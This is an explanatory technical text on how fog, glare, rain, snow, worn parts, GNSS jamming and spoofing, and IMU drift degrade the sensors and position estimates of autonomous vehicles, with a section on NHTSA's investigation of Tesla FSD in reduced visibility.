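In fog with a visibility of 100 metres, β is 0.03 per metre. A dark car 50 metres away keeps e^(−1.5), or 22%, of its contrast. If the car differs from the background by 150 brightness levels out of 256 at close range, the difference shrinks to about 33 levels at 50 metres and 7 or 8 at 100 metres. Unlike the lorry in the glare, this car is still in the image, and software can stretch the contrast to restore it, but at 100 metres this also amplifies the noise by a factor of 20.

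The loss of contrast with distance matters most at high speed. If a detector needs a difference of 20 levels to find the dark car, it will find it in this fog at up to 67 metres. An automated car travelling at 30 metres per second needs 73 metres to stop, given the reaction time and dry-road braking assumed in the previous section.

Real glare often combines the two effects. Sunlight scatters off scratches and dirt on the lens and spreads a veil of light over the image. This lowers the contrast of near and distant objects alike, even where no photosite is saturated.

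### What simulated faults did to detectors and driving

To measure how much each fault matters, Ceccarelli and Secci wrote software that adds the faults to clean images. They defined 130 variants, including 36 patterns of dirt and 25 strengths of blur, and applied them to about 500 street scenes from KITTI, a public set of driving recordings from Karlsruhe. They then ran six object detectors on the images to find cars. Four used one camera, and the other two used a stereo pair in which the researchers corrupted only one image.

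The table gives average precision, on a scale from 0 to 100, for the four single-camera detectors. Each range runs from the lowest-scoring detector to the highest.

| Fault | Average over all variants | Worst variant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86–89 | – |
| Dirt on the lens (36 variants) | 84–88 | 74–78 |
| Scratched or cracked lens (16) | 82–87 | 60–72 |
| Raindrops on the lens (5) | 67–74 | 21–41 |
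| Uncorrected chromatic aberration (4) | 10–31 | 1–14 |

These scores are hard to predict from how bad an image looks to a person. Scattering 500 dead pixels over the image lowered no detector's score by more than about 4 points. With a moderately strong blur, every detector scored 60 or below, although a person could still make out the vehicles. Flare lowered the single-camera detectors' scores by roughly 30 points.

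Removing colour brought the scores of all four single-camera detectors below 10, although people easily recognise cars in black-and-white films. None of the detectors had trained on images with altered colours, which may partly explain the low scores. Darkening may also have contributed. The software multiplied the red, green and blue values by 0.30, 0.59 and 0.11, which would have made the images much darker unless it then added the three results together.

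One of the stereo detectors, Disp R-CNN, responded to the mildest chromatic aberration in a way that would be dangerous on the road. It still found most cars in the image, and its score for this fell only from 90 to 80. But its score for placing the cars in three-dimensional space fell from 58 to 2. A stereo system works out distance from how far an object shifts sideways between the two images:

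distance = f × camera separation / shift

If two cameras have a focal length of 700 pixels and are half a metre apart, a car 35 metres away shifts by 10 pixels between their images. A one-pixel error in matching the images changes the estimated distance to about 32 or 39 metres. The coloured fringes in one of the images probably disrupted this matching, so the detector reported real cars in the wrong places.

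Scores on still images don't show whether a car would crash, so Ceccarelli and Secci also ran 2,700 trips in CARLA, a driving simulator, with software that steered by a single camera. The software made 150 trips with clean images and 150 with each of 17 faults. It had 4 collisions with clean images, 5 with one dead pixel and 6 with banding. It did worst with blur, noise, condensation, a broken lens and a completely black image. Some trips with the black image succeeded only because the car rolled down a straight road and met nothing. Most collisions happened in turns. On straight roads the software could usually still avoid the vehicle in front.

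Training on damaged images, a common remedy, did not solve the problem here. The driving software had trained on blurred and noisy images, yet blur and noise were still among the faults it handled worst. It also did worse with a broken lens than the object detectors, which had coped with most kinds of lens damage. This difference may come from the set-up, because the simulator test used only one pattern of lens damage and images of 384 by 160 pixels. Still, it suggests that a good detection score with a damaged lens is weak evidence that a car can drive safely with one.

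The networks in these tests are several years old, and every fault was artificial and lasted the whole trip. This makes the results more useful for comparing faults than for estimating how often a current car would crash. Ceccarelli and Secci also left flare out of the trips because it depends on where the sun is and how the vehicle moves.

### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

A large US investigation of Tesla covers sun glare, among other conditions. Tesla sells Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that drives the car while a human supervises. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021 and relying on cameras alone. It also developed a degradation detection system, meant to detect when the cameras' view has become too poor, and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update.

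On 28 November 2023, a Tesla with FSD engaged hit and killed a pedestrian in reduced visibility. Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began working to improve the degradation detection system the next day. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation, PE24031, into about 2.4 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes, including the fatal one, in which a Tesla entered an area of sun glare, fog, airborne dust or similar conditions.

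In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. Electrek (2026) reports that the analysis covers roughly 3.2 million vehicles and is the last step before the agency either closes a case or pushes for a recall. The case now concerns nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured.

In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed by then, FSD failed to detect the poor visibility or didn't alert the driver until just before impact. Tesla's answers also revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The agency believes the true number could be higher, because limitations in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a uniform search for crashes.

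Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the improved degradation detection system might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. An earlier alert can affect a crash without preventing it.

In 2024 NHTSA described the alleged defect in FSD as a failure to "react appropriately" to reduced visibility, but by 2026 as a failure "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately". Under the newer wording, glare and dust are expected to degrade a camera, and the alleged defect is that FSD doesn't detect this. An image that shows no car ahead can mean that the road is empty or that the camera can't see the car. Occupancy grids deal with a similar ambiguity by marking hidden areas as unknown. Without a separate estimate of how well its cameras can see, FSD has no basis for slowing down or asking the driver to take over.

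NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, a letter to Tesla dated 2 July 2026, defines reduced visibility as circumstances, such as airborne obscurants or light sources, that the vehicle "cannot clear" and that stop FSD from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. Ordinary rain and darkness may fall outside this definition because a car has wipers and headlights. NHTSA adds that a camera may handle incoming light by adjusting its exposure, though the example of the lorry and the pedestrian shows that this can cause other problems.

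The letter then asks Tesla for four time intervals:

- from the moment the obscured area comes into view until FSD recognises the problem
- from that recognition until FSD decides whether to stay engaged
- from the first detection until the driver receives an alert
- from the alert until FSD disengages

If FSD took two seconds to recognise a dust cloud and one more to alert the driver, a car at 30 metres per second would travel 90 metres before the driver knew anything was wrong. NHTSA also asks which conditions FSD cannot recognise at all.

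NHTSA also asks why, in 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" warning from red to yellow and removed the chime. It asks what Tesla has done since April 2023 to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the needless braking that follows, and whether the system then missed more real cases. Reducing false detections can increase missed ones, the same trade-off between precision and recall that object detectors face. The agency also asks how many examples of fog, glare and dust the training data contained, which implies that at least part of the degradation detection system is a trained classifier. Such a classifier may be unreliable in conditions that were rare in its training data.

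In one request, NHTSA asks for the emails, test records and safety assessments behind "Radar Saves Us", an internal Tesla document that the company had handed over earlier in the investigation. The agency considers the document particularly relevant to the design changes and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The title suggests that someone at Tesla saw a benefit in radar, but the letter doesn't describe the document's argument or name its author. Radar would probably have helped in glare and dust. A later section covers how much a second type of sensor helps when cameras fail.

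Tesla's main technical answer is "direct photon-counting", which it described on an April 2025 earnings call as a breakthrough that eliminates the degradation its cameras experience in glare. As of March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released it or which cars had it. If the term means that the neural network works on the sensor's raw readings, it could preserve detail that the image signal processor (ISP) discards. A 12-bit sensor distinguishes 4,096 levels of brightness, while an ordinary 8-bit image has 256. But raw readings can't recover an object from saturated photosites or undo the scattering of light by fog or dust.

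Tesla has made broader claims in public. When a post described FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, replied that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". The company also wrote that FSD can drive in whiteouts. NHTSA asks whether these statements are accurate and whether they imply more capability than the system has. Tesla does state in a footnote on its website that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous.

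Much of the evidence may stay confidential, because Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) asks NHTSA to withhold marked parts of the company's data on eight incidents. Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including those about "Radar Saves Us", photon-counting and the details of each crash. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a recall or a decision to close the case.

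## What do fog, rain, snow and worn parts do to LiDAR and radar?

LiDAR and radar send out their own signals, so they work in the dark, and low sun affects them much less than it affects cameras. But the signal has to reach the object and come back, and fog, water or dirt can weaken it in both directions.

### How a LiDAR decides that something is there

A laser pulse that hits a wall 30 metres away returns after 200 nanoseconds. The LiDAR times the return by recording how much light arrives in each of a series of short time slots. A slot of 1 nanosecond corresponds to 15 centimetres of distance. The resulting curve, called the waveform, has a peak for the wall and many small bumps from daylight and electronic noise. The LiDAR reports a point only where a peak rises above a detection threshold, and it usually keeps only the two or three strongest peaks for each pulse.

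A low detection threshold adds false points to the point cloud. Suppose a LiDAR measures 204,800 directions per frame, with 700 time slots for each, and the noise follows a bell curve. With the threshold at five standard deviations above the noise average, about 40 false points appear in each frame. At four standard deviations, there are about 4,500. Designers therefore set the threshold fairly high, and weak echoes from dark or distant objects fall below it.

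The LiDAR range equation, here in simplified form, gives the strength of an echo from distance R:

P(R) = K·ρ·e^(−2αR) / R²

K stands for the laser's power and the sensor's optics, and ρ is the share of light the object reflects. The reflected light spreads out on its way back, so the echo weakens with R². The coefficient α measures how quickly the air removes light from the beam, and the factor of 2 is there because the light makes the trip twice.

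*FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026), a set of simulated driving recordings, uses an α of 0.06 per metre for fog with 50-metre visibility. A target at 30 metres then returns e^(−3.6), or about 3%, of its clear-air signal, and one at 50 metres returns about 0.25%. A camera does better, keeping 5% of an object's contrast at 50 metres, because the light reaching it crosses the fog only once.

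The table shows the equation's results for the three fog densities in FogDrive. The last column assumes a LiDAR that can detect a given object up to 200 metres away in clear air.

| Visibility | α per metre | Signal left at 30 m | Signal left at 50 m | Greatest range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | about 0 | 100% | 100% | 200 m |
| 165 m | 0.018 | 34% | 17% | 64 m |
| 100 m | 0.03 | 17% | 5% | 48 m |
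| 50 m | 0.06 | 3% | 0.25% | 31 m |

A car that has to stop within 31 metres can travel at up to about 42 mph, assuming the same reaction time and dry-road braking used earlier for blind areas. Doubling the laser's power would add 83 metres of range in clear air, but only 4 metres in the densest fog.

### Light that comes back from the fog itself

The calculation leaves out backscatter, the light that droplets scatter back to the sensor. Most of it comes from nearby droplets. By the same equation, a layer of this fog 5 metres away returns about 700 times as much light as an equally thick layer 30 metres away. If the fog's echo is stronger than the car's, a LiDAR that reports one point per pulse places that point in the fog and does not report the car.

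Missing points and false points lead to different mistakes. If too few points come back from a cyclist, the detector misses her and the car may not brake. A cluster of false points can pass for an obstacle, and the car may then brake hard without reason while traffic is behind it. Both faults can also cause errors in occupancy grids. When no echo returns, the pulse may have travelled into open space or the fog may have scattered it, so software that marks the whole line as free may be wrong. A false point 4 metres away causes everything behind it to be marked as unknown.

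*Evaluating LiDAR Perception Algorithms for All-Weather Autonomy* (2025) ranks false points as the most severe effect of bad weather on LiDAR, ahead of shorter range and weaker echoes. That ranking suits software that has to clean up a point cloud, but for a car at speed, failing to detect a cyclist is usually more dangerous than detecting some false points.

Researchers long had little real fog data to work with. Seeing Through Fog, a dataset that Bijelic and colleagues published in 2020, covers about 10,000 kilometres of driving with natural fog and snow, but the researchers could not control how dense the fog was. In 2021, Hahner and colleagues added simulated fog to point clouds recorded in clear weather, which makes the density adjustable. Their model spreads the fog evenly, whereas real fog is often patchy.

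Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues (2026), in *Fog-FWL*, measured LiDAR returns through patchy fog. They placed one to three vehicles 10 to 20 metres from an experimental LiDAR in a car park, blew machine-made fog in front of them and recorded 7,527 frames of raw waveforms. In the densest of three grades of fog, the vehicles returned less than 40% of their clear-air signal. Their echo was the strongest peak for 11.6% of the laser rays aimed at them, and among the three strongest for 34.9%.

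In the middle grade of fog, the vehicles still returned 40% to 70% of their normal signal, which should be plenty at such short range. Yet their echo was the strongest peak for only 26.4% of rays, probably because the fog's own echo was stronger. A more sensitive detector would not solve that problem. The test used artificial fog and a single sensor, but the only earlier set of real foggy waveforms contained 13 frames.

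Keeping more peaks per pulse would recover some of these vehicles but also let in more false peaks, such as those from mirror images behind glass. In *Ghost-FWL* (2026), a related dataset recorded in clear weather, a detector using conventionally processed data mistook 67.9% of these mirror images for pedestrians. Using the full waveform to remove them before detection reduced this to 1.34%.

### The object matters as much as the weather

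For *Empirical Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle’s LiDAR Detection Performance Degradation* (2023), researchers in South Korea drove a car with a 32-beam LiDAR past 60-centimetre-wide square signs of five materials in artificial rain and fog. They made five runs for each combination of weather and distance. In fog with 50 metres of visibility, the steel sign produced no points at 20 metres or beyond. A sign with retroreflective film, which sends light back towards its source, lost only 26% of its points at 50 metres.

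The review *Multimodal Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) states as a general finding that LiDAR registers no points beyond 20 metres in such fog. That matches the result for the steel sign but not for the retroreflective one. A point cloud recorded in fog may therefore show a road sign clearly but contain no points from a person in dark clothes standing next to it.

The effect of rain also depends on the surface. The review cites experiments in which heavy rain of 45 millimetres an hour cut the distance at which LiDAR recognised objects by about 30% and the number of valid points by 45%. In the Korean test, LiDAR could no longer detect a black sheet only 10 metres away once the rain reached 20 millimetres an hour, but in lighter rain the same sheet produced more points than in dry weather. A transparent plastic sign also produced more points in lighter rain, probably because water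 droplets on its surface reflected light that would otherwise have passed through.

Natural weather can have the same effect. From January 2022 to March 2024, Britain's National Physical Laboratory and Met Office ran LiDAR, radar and cameras side by side at an outdoor test site. Smith, Dudley and colleagues (2026) examine a few days of this record in detail in *Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision*. In both heavy rain and fog, bright targets reflected less light to the LiDAR but produced more points, which the researchers attribute to wet surfaces. The number of points on an object is therefore a poor guide to how well a LiDAR is working.

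Yang and Bos (2026), in *Beyond the Snowflakes*, studied 2,050 LiDAR scans from Michigan's Upper Peninsula in which snowflakes made up between 0.7% and 28% of the points. All five object detectors they tested found cars more reliably in heavier snowfall, because the cars in those scans had more LiDAR points on them. The snowflakes still impaired detection, since filtering them out raised the scores further at every snowfall intensity.

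Yang and Bos suggest, but have not tested, that settled snow made the cars slightly larger and their shiny surfaces more matt, so that they scattered more light back to the sensor. If they are right, simulations such as the one by Hahner and colleagues leave out a relevant effect. That simulation models falling snow but not snow lying on cars, and detection in it gets steadily worse. Snowstorms would still be unsafe for LiDAR, because a pedestrian who has just stepped outside has no settled snow on her to make her easier to detect.

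### Spray

On a wet motorway, a vehicle's tyres throw up a cloud of water behind it. *SemanticSpray++* (2024) uses recordings from tests in which a car followed a small car or a large van at 20 to 30 metres, at speeds from 50 to 130 km/h. For *Energy-based Detection of Adverse Weather Effects in LiDAR Data* (2023), researchers hand-labelled LiDAR points from the same series of tests and counted about four spray points for every nine points on vehicles. Because the cloud stays directly behind the vehicle as it moves, software could easily mistake the two for one longer vehicle and underestimate the gap.

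Spray from a vehicle can also hide that vehicle from LiDAR. In *A Benchmark for Spray from Nearby Cutting Vehicles* (2021), droplets settled on a LiDAR that had no cleaning system and blocked part of its view. The detector then missed the vehicle throwing up the spray.

### Worn parts, dirty covers and other LiDARs

Researchers know much less about how wear affects LiDARs than about how wet weather does. Goelles and colleagues reviewed 95 publications up to 2019, of which 46 mentioned bad environmental conditions and only two covered mounting problems. Possenti and colleagues describe how LiDAR parts fail, but not how often.

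A laser diode loses power as it ages. If the LiDAR in the fog table lost half its laser power, its range in clear air would fall from 200 to 141 metres. In the densest fog, its range would fall only from 31 to 27 metres, so a fading laser could easily go unnoticed in a bad-weather test. The remaining points are still accurate, so they give no sign of the fault. An ageing photodetector also shortens the range, and its extra noise adds false points. Worn thermal paste can cause both problems because it lets the sensor run hotter, which reduces the light it emits and increases noise.

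In a rotating LiDAR, wear in the bearings or motor can slow the scan, narrow the field of view or lower the resolution. Solid-state designs with tiny moving mirrors are less affected by this. Vibration can shift a lens or loosen a connector. A failing timing circuit drops frames or stops the output.

A single dead beam can matter at long range. The LiDAR in the Michigan recordings has 64 beams spaced about half a degree apart, so at 50 metres neighbouring beams are 45 centimetres apart. Two or three of them would reach a child 1.2 metres tall. If one of those beams fails, it leaves a gap of 90 centimetres, and only one beam may reach the child.

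A dirty cover weakens both the outgoing pulse and the returning echo. If a film of dirt lets through 70% of the light each way, 49% of the signal remains and the clear-air range drops to 140 metres. A thick patch of mud completely blocks the sensor's view in one direction, and reflections from the dirt can cause false detections.

Crosstalk occurs when a LiDAR picks up another LiDAR's pulse and treats it as its own echo. If that pulse arrives 100 nanoseconds after the sensor fired, the sensor reports an object 15 metres away. Two LiDARs are not normally synchronised, so these false points tend to move from frame to frame, which makes them easier to filter than a steady reflection.

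Calibration drifts as the sensor warms up or cools down. A timing error of 1 nanosecond moves every point by 15 centimetres, and an angular error shifts distant points sideways. Both errors bias the whole point cloud.

### How radar gets through fog and what still misleads it

Car radars commonly transmit at 77 gigahertz, a wavelength of about 4 millimetres. Fog droplets are 1 to 40 micrometres across, at least a hundred times smaller, so they barely disturb radar waves. A LiDAR's wavelength is about 0.9 micrometres, close to the size of the smallest droplets, so the same fog scatters it strongly. Raindrops are often a millimetre or more across, which is large enough to affect radar.

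On 20 October 2022, rain mixed with some hail fell on the British test site at more than 100 millimetres an hour. The radar echo from a reflector 175 metres away dropped by 20 decibels, to a hundredth of its normal strength, and the target almost disappeared. A radar echo weakens with the fourth power of distance because the wave spreads out on the way to the target and again on the way back, so the loss was equivalent to moving the reflector from 175 to about 550 metres away.

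Rain like this is rare. Smith and colleagues recorded 1,062 hours of rain, averaging about 1.3 millimetres an hour. They found that the echo lost roughly 0.16 decibels for each additional millimetre of rain an hour, so average rain would weaken it by 0.2 decibels and rain of 10 millimetres an hour by about 1.6. This linear fit is less accurate in the heaviest rain, and it is based on one target on one day.

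Water on surfaces was a more persistent problem. During a foggy night in March 2022, visibility stayed low and roughly constant, but the radar echoes kept getting weaker. Smith and colleagues attribute this to water collecting on the reflectors and the sensor. The echo from one of the three reflectors was still weak after the fog had cleared.

Radar also produces ghosts through a process called multipath. Suppose a car is 40 metres ahead and a smooth wall runs 5 metres to one side. Some of the signal bounces off the wall on the way to the car and again on the way back. The radar then reports a second car 41 metres away, behind the wall. This ghost is harder to dismiss than a snowflake because it persists from frame to frame and moves like a real vehicle. *Ghost Points Matter*, a 2025 paper on radar in tunnels, locates real vehicles by tracing the ghosts' reflections backwards. But the radar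 it uses does not measure height, so vehicles in different places can produce a ghost at the same point.

Other radars can also interfere. A signal that arrives directly from another car's radar travels only one way, so its power falls with the square of the distance, while an echo's falls with the fourth power. A fairly distant radar can therefore drown out the echo from a nearby pedestrian. Matos and colleagues list four remedies. The receiver can cut out the corrupted measurements and reconstruct them, the radar can change its signal after it detects interference, or it can monitor the whole band and adapt continuously. A control centre can also schedule the radars of all the cars in an area, which would require manufacturers to cooperate.

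A knock to the bumper can leave a radar pointing the wrong way. If it is off by 2 degrees, a car 100 metres ahead appears 3.5 metres to one side of its true position, roughly in the next lane. The measured distance and speed are still almost right, so the track looks normal.

### Radar as the all-weather backup

Many researchers treat radar as the sensor that keeps working when the others fail. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) leaves the radar data unchanged in its simulated bad weather, citing studies that found only negligible effects from fog and rain. FogDrive does the same for fog. Panwar and colleagues then find that radar improves detection at every fog density, but fog cannot affect radar in the simulation, so the result is weak evidence about a real radar with a wet cover. The assumption that weather barely affects radar is reasonable for the fog itself, but the British measurements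 contradict it for very heavy rain.

*4D mmWave Radar for Sensing Enhancement in Adverse Environments* (2025), a review, reports that when machines tracked their own movement by LiDAR alone, their position estimates drifted badly in dense smoke, and that adding radar helped. The "4D" refers to newer radars that measure height as well as distance, direction and speed. With an older radar, it can be hard for software to tell a stopped lorry from a sign above the road.

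Radar's main weakness as a backup is its coarse angular resolution. The smallest angle it can resolve is roughly its wavelength divided by its antenna's width. For a 10-centimetre antenna that is about 2.2 degrees, or nearly 2 metres at 50 metres away. The LiDAR that Ikeda and colleagues used takes a reading every 0.1 degrees, or every 9 centimetres at that distance.

Even when bad weather damages LiDAR's data and cuts much of its range, its better resolution may still make it a useful addition to cameras and radar. In *RAF* (2026), which tests combinations of sensors in adverse weather, adding LiDAR to one camera-and-radar detector raised its score from 41.5 to 66.4.

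Radar is a good backup for following another vehicle through fog because it measures the distance and speed of large metal objects well. It is much less suited to finding a pedestrian next to a parked car. Her speed can separate her echo from the car's if she is walking, but the two echoes may merge if she is standing still.

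## How do satellite-navigation and motion-sensor errors put a machine in the wrong place?

Cameras, LiDAR and radar measure where things are relative to the vehicle. A self-driving car also needs to know its own position, because its map stores lane boundaries, speed limits and stop lines at fixed locations. If the car is 4 metres from the position its software has calculated, it may detect the lorry ahead correctly and still assign it to the wrong lane. Most machines work out their position from satellite navigation (GNSS) and an inertial measurement unit (IMU). GNSS errors can appear suddenly but don't build up, while IMU errors start tiny and keep growing.

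### Four unknowns, four satellites

Each navigation satellite broadcasts its orbit and the exact time of sending. The receiver notes when the signal arrives, subtracts the sending time and multiplies by the speed of light to get a distance. GPS satellites orbit about 20,200 kilometres up, so even a signal from directly overhead takes 67 milliseconds. The satellites carry atomic clocks, but the receiver has a cheap quartz clock. If that clock is wrong by a microsecond, every distance is wrong by 300 metres, so the receiver treats its own clock error as one more unknown. The measured distance to satellite i is:

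ρᵢ = √[(x − xᵢ)² + (y − yᵢ)² + (z − zᵢ)²] + c·δ + eᵢ

Here (x, y, z) is the receiver's position, (xᵢ, yᵢ, zᵢ) is the satellite's, δ is the receiver's clock error, c is the speed of light and eᵢ is the effect of all other errors. Three coordinates and a clock error make four unknowns, so the receiver needs at least four satellites. It starts from a guess and adjusts all four numbers until the calculated distances match the measured ones as closely as possible.

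Along a straight line, two transmitters are enough. Put them 1,000 metres apart with the receiver somewhere between them, x metres from the first. The measured distances are x + cδ and 1,000 − x + cδ, and subtracting one from the other gives:

x = (ρ₁ − ρ₂ + 1,000) / 2

A delay that lengthens both distances equally doesn't affect the calculated position, because the receiver treats it as a clock error. A delay that adds 20 metres to ρ₁ alone moves the calculated position by 10 metres and changes the clock term by the other 10. The two measurements still fit the wrong answer exactly. The same happens in three dimensions with exactly four satellites. The receiver needs a fifth to have a spare measurement for checking the others.

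### Delays, reflections and blocked satellites

Free electrons in the upper atmosphere delay the signal by 40.3·N/f² metres, where N is the number of electrons in a column one metre square along the signal's path and f is the frequency. With N at 5 × 10¹⁷, a plausible daytime value, the error at the main GPS frequency of 1.575 gigahertz is 8 metres. A receiver that uses two frequencies can calculate and remove most of this delay, because the lower-frequency signal arrives later. The lower atmosphere adds about 2.4 metres for a satellite overhead and roughly ten times as much for one near the horizon, but simple models predict this well. Errors in the satellites' clocks and orbits usually add a metre or so. As a result, a standard receiver under open sky gives a position within 2 to 5 metres of the true one.

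Buildings cause larger errors. If a wall stands 15 metres behind the receiver and the satellite is 40 degrees above the horizon in front of it, the signal reflected from the wall travels 2 × 15 × cos 40°, or 23 metres, further than the direct one. A receiver that gets both signals can often limit the error. If another building blocks the direct signal, the receiver gets only the reflection, and its measured distance to the satellite is 23 metres too long. Errors of this kind always make the distance too long, so they don't average out to zero.

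Tall buildings also hide the satellites to either side of a street. The remaining satellites, overhead or along the street, locate the car much more accurately along the street than across it. Engineers describe the effect of satellite geometry with a factor called dilution of precision, which multiplies the typical distance error. If that error is 3 metres, a factor of 1.5 gives a position error of about 4.5 metres, and a factor of 5 gives an error of 15 metres. Total errors of 10 to 50 metres are common in streets between tall buildings, and a lane is only about 3.5 metres wide.

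Reference stations at known locations can measure the signal delays shared by all receivers in the area, then broadcast corrections. In open country, these corrections let a suitable receiver find its position to within centimetres. They can't correct the error from a signal that reflects off a wall next to the car, because the station doesn't receive that reflection.

### Jamming and spoofing

GNSS signals reach the ground with a power of about 10⁻¹⁶ watts, so other transmitters can easily drown them out. This is called jamming, and it usually leaves the receiver without a position. The airline trade association IATA's *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) lists personal privacy devices, faulty television transmitters and the military among the possible sources. Solar storms can have the same effect.

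Spoofing means broadcasting counterfeit signals that receivers accept as genuine. The spoofer then controls the distances in the equation above, and if those distances agree with each other, the receiver calculates a false position that looks valid. IATA considers spoofing a greater safety risk than jamming. A crew usually notices jamming at once but may get no warning of a false position.

In data that IATA collects from the aircraft of more than 300 operators, GPS losses rose from 28.1 per 1,000 flights in 2021 to 39.9 in 2023 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025, an increase of 43% from 2023 to 2025. Over the same two years, incident reports rose by 67% for jamming and 193% for spoofing, according to IATA's *Annual Review 2026* (2026), though crews' growing awareness may account for part of that rise. The loss rate can miss aircraft that received a false position without losing the signal, and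 IATA is still developing a separate measure for spoofing.

Interference surged around the Strait of Hormuz during the conflict with Iran. In an advisory to merchant ships on 10 March 2026, the Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC, 2026) counted more than 600 disruptions in 24 hours, affecting several hundred ships and other maritime assets. Schuler (2026), in *Electronic Fog of War*, describes ships that appeared on tracking maps to be sailing in straight lines towards the strait when they were not. In early August, JMIC (2026) still listed recurring interference in the Gulf.

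Using several satellite systems at once offers limited protection, because interference can cover all their frequencies and disrupt them together (a common-cause fault). In October 2025, JMIC (2025) received reports of trouble with ship equipment that used the American, European and Russian systems together. The same month, according to Freight News' *UKMTO warns of AIS jamming in Red Sea region*, Qatar suspended all maritime navigation because of GPS problems and partially lifted the ban two days later.

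Katola (2026) reports that northern Europe had two large waves of GPS jamming in November 2026, and that a Finnair flight approaching Kuopio had to climb away and land from another direction. The affected areas change so often that EASA (2026), the EU's aviation safety agency, updates its list of them every week.

### A flight through jamming in New Mexico

Just after midnight on 14 May 2026, an air ambulance flew into the Capitan Mountains in New Mexico while the US military was jamming GPS in the area. Both pilots and both flight nurses died. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026) reconstructs the flight from tracking data and radio calls.

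About eight minutes after take-off, a controller told the crew they were 1,000 feet above their assigned altitude. The pilot replied that the plane had lost GPS and asked for a heading. The crew first requested a GPS-based landing approach, then switched to one that uses radio beams from the runway. The crews of three other aircraft also reported losing GPS, and one had trouble identifying the ground beacon the controller had directed them to.

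Air traffic control asked the military to stop jamming, and by 00:07 the plane's position broadcasts were back to normal. A minute later, the crew reported that they could see Ruidoso, their destination, and would continue by sight. Controllers then told the military it could resume, and at 00:10 the broadcasts became patchy again. The night was clear but moonless, and a ridge rising to 10,201 feet lay between the plane and the airport. The plane hit it at about 9,950 feet. The crash started a forest fire that burned for weeks, according to *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed* (Funk, 2026).

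The NTSB has not yet stated a cause. A safety bulletin, the U.S. Department of the Interior's *GPS Interference Testing* (2026), says the jamming "may have contributed" to the crew's loss of navigation. It is harder to tell whether the jamming contributed to the crash, because the crew had chosen to fly by sight several minutes earlier and official notices had warned of the jamming. It might have done so by disrupting a terrain warning system. IATA lists false and missing terrain warnings among the effects of interference, but the preliminary report doesn't mention whether the plane had such a system. A separate flight tracker on board recorded GPS positions all the way to the mountain, so at least one receiver kept working.

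Spoofing may have caused the container ship MSC Antonia to run aground off Jeddah on 10 May 2025. Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing grounding* (2025) reports that the ship's position broadcasts had jumped around and at one point put it some 80 kilometres inland. Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* cites several analyses that attribute the grounding to deliberate interference, though the shipping company has not confirmed this. The broadcasts don't show which position the crew was steering by. A crew would reject a position in the desert but could easily accept a false one a few hundred metres to one side of a reef.

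### What an IMU gets wrong

An IMU needs no outside signal, so jamming can't affect it. Its software adds up the gyroscope readings to track which way the machine is facing. It uses that orientation to subtract gravity from the accelerometer readings, then adds up the remainder twice, once to get velocity and again to get distance. Errors in the readings get added up too. A common model for one axis is:

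reading = (1 + s) × true value + b₀ + b(t) + n(t)

The bias has a constant part, b₀, and a part that drifts, b(t). Much of the drift comes from temperature. If an accelerometer's bias shifts by 0.1 mg per degree (1 mg is a thousandth of the acceleration of gravity), it changes by 1 mg when the sensor warms by 10 degrees.

The scale error s matters only when the machine moves. A gyroscope with a scale error of 0.1% measures a 90-degree turn as 90.09 degrees. If the car then drives straight for a kilometre, its estimated position ends up 1.6 metres to one side of its true position.

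The noise n(t) averages out in the readings, but the error it adds to their running total typically grows with the square root of time. Engineers call this a random walk. A gyroscope specified at 0.3 degrees per square root of an hour has a typical angle error of 0.04 degrees after a minute and 0.3 degrees after an hour.

Vibration can also bias a sensor. A drone's propellers shake its accelerometers back and forth, and the readings in opposite directions should cancel. But if the sensor adds an error of 0.0001·a² g, where a is the acceleration in g, the error is positive in both directions and doesn't cancel. Vibration with an amplitude of 5 g then causes an average error of 0.00125 g. Very fast motion can saturate the sensor, which then keeps reporting its maximum value.

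Engineers measure noise and drift with an Allan variance plot. They leave the sensor motionless for several hours, cut the recording into blocks of length τ, and average the readings in each block. They then compare each average, ȳₖ, with the next one:

σ²(τ) = ½ × the mean of (ȳₖ₊₁ − ȳₖ)²

They repeat this for many block lengths and plot σ against τ on logarithmic scales. For short blocks, noise dominates and σ falls in proportion to 1/√τ, for example from 60 degrees per hour at 1 second to 6 at 100 seconds. The curve then flattens at a level called the bias instability, which is roughly the best precision with which averaging can determine the bias. For still longer blocks, the curve rises again because the bias has time to drift between blocks.

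Subtracting one average from the next removes any constant bias, so the plot doesn't show it. Testing a motionless sensor in a laboratory also doesn't measure scale error or the effects of vibration and saturation. The bias instability on a data sheet is therefore a best case, and a sensor on a hot, shaking drone can perform much worse.

### How fast the error grows without GNSS

If an accelerometer has an uncorrected bias b, the velocity error after t seconds is bt and the position error is ½bt². A bias of 1 mg is 0.00981 m/s², so after 60 seconds without GNSS the position is off by ½ × 0.00981 × 60², or about 18 metres.

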